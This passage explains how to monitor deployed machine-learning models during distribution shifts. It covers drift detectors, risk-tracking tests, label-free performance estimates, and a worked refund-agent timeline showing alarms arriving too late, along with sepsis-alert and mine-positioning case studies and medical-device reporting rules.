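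When the error rate changes slowly, by at most b per result, the window tends to grow to a length on the order of b^(−2/3). If the error rate changes eight times more slowly, the window becomes about four times longer, so its average includes older results.

Published comparisons of detectors can hide the trade-off between speed and reliability. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes within a maximum delay after a known change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* expresses detection time as a share of that maximum, but averages it only over the changes a detector caught. Leaving out the missed changes can make a poor detector look better than it is, so the paper advises also reporting the share of changes caught. In *What Changed?* (2026), one method that allows constant checking had no false alarms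 but took 20% longer to detect changes.

### When the system recovers before the alarm

A model that adapts quickly can remove the evidence that a monitor needs. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied a group of decision trees that keep learning and replace outdated trees. A separate monitor added up the model's excess errors:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − d),

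where p₀ is the normal error rate and d a small allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit λ. If λ is 25, d is 0.01 and the error rate jumps by 50 points, this takes about 51 results. A model that recovers after 40 results produces a total of only about 20, so there is usually no alarm.

With a limit of 25, the monitor missed every change smaller than 11 points, 8% of changes of about 33 points, and 96% of changes of 50 points. The largest changes were harder to detect than medium ones because the model adapted to them faster. With a limit of 8, the monitor reliably caught changes above 15 points, but it raised far too many false alarms when the model also made errors under normal conditions.

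ADWIN avoids this problem because it compares averages instead of adding up errors, but it can miss changes when it runs too rarely. A popular software library runs the test only after every 32nd result by default. Minato and colleagues found that, with this setting, ADWIN missed more than half of changes above 35 points. When it checked after every result, it missed fewer than 5% of changes above 30 points.

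All these experiments supplied correct answers immediately, so faster labelling would not have solved the problem. An operator could instead run a frozen copy of the model on the same requests without showing its answers to users. The copy would not adapt, so its errors would continue long enough for a monitor to detect the change.

### An alarm for harmful changes only

Many changes are harmless, so an alarm for every change would waste the operator's time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) test whether a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerated amount. For a classifier, the risk can be the error rate.

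Checking an ordinary statistical test again and again makes a false alarm increasingly likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid together with a stated probability. The method works as follows:

1. Before release, use labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the normal risk.
2. As live answers arrive, update a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk.
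3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε_tol, where ε_tol is the tolerated increase.

If the risk has not risen by more than ε_tol, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, no matter how often the operator checks. This holds for any bounded loss, even when the correct answers arrive late or in batches.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones, and its error rate was allowed to rise by up to 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently push errors past that limit. Shifting their position did, although a person would probably find the shifted digits easiest to read. An alarm based only on how much the images had changed could easily have flagged the wrong distortions.

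Whether the alarm detects a lasting rise in errors depends on the tolerance and the size of the initial test. Suppose the refund agent has a 5% error rate before release and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an initial test of 1,000 cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. With the same uncertainty, U is 7.5%, and the alarm requires a lower bound above 12.5%. A lasting error rate of 12% would therefore probably never set off the alarm, even though it exceeds the tolerated 10%. A larger initial test would reduce the uncertainty and lower the alarm threshold.

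The test can also miss a short transition because, when conditions drift, it tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day, makes errors on 5% of them for 100 days and then makes 550 errors in six days, its average error rate over the 106 days is only 7.3%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every result and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ results. With δ = 0.05, that is only 20 results. To guarantee an average of at least 100 days between false alarms, which is 20,000 results for this agent, δ has to be 1/20,000.

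### Estimating performance before the answers arrive

Some methods try to avoid waiting for correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts this sequential test to work without correct answers from live use. Prati and de Faria fill in missing answers with the model's own probabilities, corrected to match past results, and replace each estimate when the correct answer arrives. But the correction is based on answers that have already arrived, so after a change it still reflects the old conditions.

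Leest and colleagues instead recreate current conditions in old data whose correct answers are known. They distinguish changes in the population, such as customers becoming less active, from recording faults, such as a failed join between two tables that sets customers' activity to zero. Both can produce the same input values, but they affect the model's accuracy differently.

Suppose a music service uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and a fault has erased the ages of 60% of current customers. The tester takes past customers who are known to have stayed or left, erases the same share of their ages and fills the gaps with the default value the live system uses. The tester then weights these customers so that their mix of countries and listening activity matches that of current customers. The model's score on the altered, weighted records estimates its current performance.

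In an illustration, Leest and colleagues compared two existing methods, reweighting and optimal transport, with assuming that performance had not changed. Reweighting treats every change as a change in population, while optimal transport treats it as a change in how data are recorded. The table shows the average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

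| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

The main experiments used twelve public datasets and three further prediction tasks, with deliberately introduced faults. Recreating both kinds of change generally gave the best estimates. For subscriber predictions with missing data, its estimates of F1 were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. But for F1 on loan default predictions with missing data, assuming no change was slightly better. In most of these experiments, the researchers also gave the method an advantage by specifying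 which faults they had introduced.

The method assumes that customers who match on the variables used for weighting still behave as they did before. That assumption may not have held in a twelve-week example, where the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Correct answers took 37 days to arrive, so those that would have revealed the fall came only after the twelve weeks were over. Leest and colleagues don't know what caused the fall, but it was not the faults they had introduced.

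These estimates would not help with the refund agent. Customers' requests look the same after the tool switches to cents, so an estimate based on old requests and old correct actions would stay at 95%.

### A timeline in which the alarm comes too late

Suppose the refund agent normally gets 5% of its 200 daily refunds wrong, and the shop's accountants check each refund exactly 30 days later. The tool switches to cents at the start of day 1. The error rate is 70% on days 1 and 2, then falls to 55%, 40%, 25% and 15% on days 3 to 6 as the agent corrects its notes after complaints. From day 7 it stays at 12%. The operator runs ADWIN on the accountants' results, with 5,000 earlier results in the window and δ = 10⁻¹².

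| Day | Agent's actual error rate | What the operator learns from the accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Errors were at 5% a month ago |
| 6 | 15% | Errors were at 5% a month ago |
| 7 | 12% | Errors were at 5% a month ago |
| 31 | 12% | Errors were at 70% on day 1; ADWIN raises an alarm |
| 36 | 12% | Errors had fallen to 15% by day 6 |
| 41 | 12% | Errors were at about 12% from day 7 to day 11 |

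ADWIN needs only about 39 results from day 1 to detect the change, and these arrive within the first five hours of day 31. By then the agent has been at its settled level for more than three weeks. It made 550 errors in the first six days and another 576 by the end of day 30, compared with 300 in a normal month.

An alarm comes after recovery whenever the label delay plus the detection delay is longer than the recovery time. Here the label delay alone is 30 days, so even a detector with no delay of its own would raise the alarm after recovery.

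The late alarm could also lead the operator to make things worse. When the newest results show an error rate of 70% on day 31, the operator might restore the agent's memory from before the change, which would bring back the old notes about euros and start a new transition. The operator should first check, say, 100 recent refunds. About 12 of them would be wrong, give or take 6, which would rule out a current error rate of 70%.

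A small daily audit would work much better. Suppose staff check 20 random refunds every evening and raise an alarm if at least five are wrong. At the normal error rate, this rule causes a false alarm about once in 13 months. At an error rate of 70%, the audit almost certainly catches the problem on the first evening. The lasting error rate of 12% sets off the alarm on about 8% of evenings, so detecting it takes 12 days on average.

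Staff can spot some signs of trouble without correct answers. The average refund would fall from tens of euros to less than one euro on the first morning, and the payments system could report that immediately. A sudden shift in the AI system's outputs gives staff a reason to check some cases the same day, though it doesn't prove that the outputs are wrong.

### Sepsis alerts and an underground positioning model

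The hospital sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19 are a historical example of monitoring a system's outputs. Wong and colleagues lined up weekly records from 24 hospitals by the date of the first case. In the eight weeks before it, 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert each day. These are the figures from the last week before the first case onwards:

| Week starts, in days after the first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
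|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the week starting on day 7, the share of patients with an alert began to rise, but the number of alerts fell slightly because there were fewer patients. Anyone watching only the number of alerts would have noticed the change a week later. The share was the same in the last two weeks, so it may have been settling, but the record ends there.

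*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* later examined the second version of the model in 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems. The second version's accuracy varied widely between institutions, and it still produced many alerts for patients without sepsis. Because this study didn't test the original model, the original's record covers only the periods before and during the change, and doesn't show whether its alerts would have returned to normal.

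A recent study covers a much longer period with only two measurements. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested models that use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to recognise sections of an old silver mine. They tested the unchanged models again 34 months later, with a newer phone. For the best type of input, median precision over all 95 trained location classes fell from 0.656 to 0.187. (Precision here is the share of predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over locations.)

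Half of that fall came from the test itself, because only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. Median precision on those 42 was 0.422. Some of the remaining loss probably occurred because the researchers had to put markers back in slightly different places. When they also accepted predictions of a neighbouring section, median precision rose to 0.636. Platte and colleagues conclude that changes in the magnetic signals account for at most 23.4 points of the fall, and some of that may be due to the new phone.

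Without measurements between the two dates, nobody can tell whether the models declined slowly or failed suddenly after a change in the mine. The study is good evidence of how much an unchanged model's performance can drop in nearly three years, but an operator could not use it to decide how often to check a model.

### Fallbacks and staged exposure

After an alarm, the operator must decide whether to keep the system running. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on an upper bound on the current error rate. The controller requests correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and calculates the bound from them. If the bound is below a set limit, the system continues, perhaps with small adjustments. If it is above the limit, the system stops answering or hands cases to people, and the controller moves towards stronger measures such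 as retraining or restoring an earlier version.

The controller requires strong evidence that the system is good enough, whereas the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the system has become worse. Requiring evidence of good performance is safer during a transition, when recent answers are scarce. However, it works only if the requested answers arrive quickly, because a bound based on last month's refunds gives little information about today's agent.

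Retraining may not fix the problem immediately either. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times on the same data, and 34 of the models failed completely, although the average score was far above chance. An operator who retrains once after a change could get one of these failed models, so the fallback should stay in place until the new model has passed its tests.

When the operator knows about a change in advance, introducing it in stages limits the damage and provides the missing control group. The payments team could move a random 5% of refunds to the new tool first. At 200 refunds a day, an error rate of 70% would cause about seven wrong refunds a day instead of 140, and staff could check all ten affected refunds every evening. The other 95% would show what happens without the change. The two groups need separate copies of the agent's memory, because otherwise notes about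 cents could cause errors in refunds that still use euros.

Label delay also limits how fast the stages can proceed. If the shop waited 30 days for the accountants' results at each of five stages, the change would take five months. With same-day checks, a few days per stage might be enough.

### Deciding when the transition is over

An operator needs a rule for removing the fallback and returning to normal checks. The rule should use only requests from after the change, since a window that also includes earlier requests mixes two error rates. It should require steady results over several windows, as in the earlier tests of sustained recovery, and an upper bound on the error rate that is below the service's limit.

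The bound can require many audited cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate in a single check is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20/(2n)), with 95% confidence, where n is the number of audited cases. If the observed rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the shop needs to audit about 600 refunds, or three full days' worth. More refined bounds need fewer cases, while bounds that allow repeated checking need more than single-check bounds of the same type.

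In the timeline, the agent's error rate settles at 12% on day 7, which is still above a limit of 10%. The transition is over in the sense that waiting longer won't help, so the operator has to remove the remaining old notes or accept a lower standard. If the only evidence comes from the accountants, the operator can't tell that the agent has settled until about day 41.

### What medical-device rules require

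Rules for medical devices require monitoring after release, but they focus on harm and on changes the manufacturer makes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. They must update safety reports at least once a year for higher-risk classes and report serious incidents within 15 days at most. They must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This last duty comes closest to covering a transition, but it depends on someone recognising the incidents.

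In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. Such a plan covers, for example, retraining after the patient population changes, but not the weeks when the old model is still used on the new patients.

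Neither set of rules specifies how often to measure performance after an environment change, or requires manufacturers to report how low performance fell or how long it took to recover. A yearly report could include an entire six-week transition in one average. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals themselves need to be able to assess and switch off alerts quickly.
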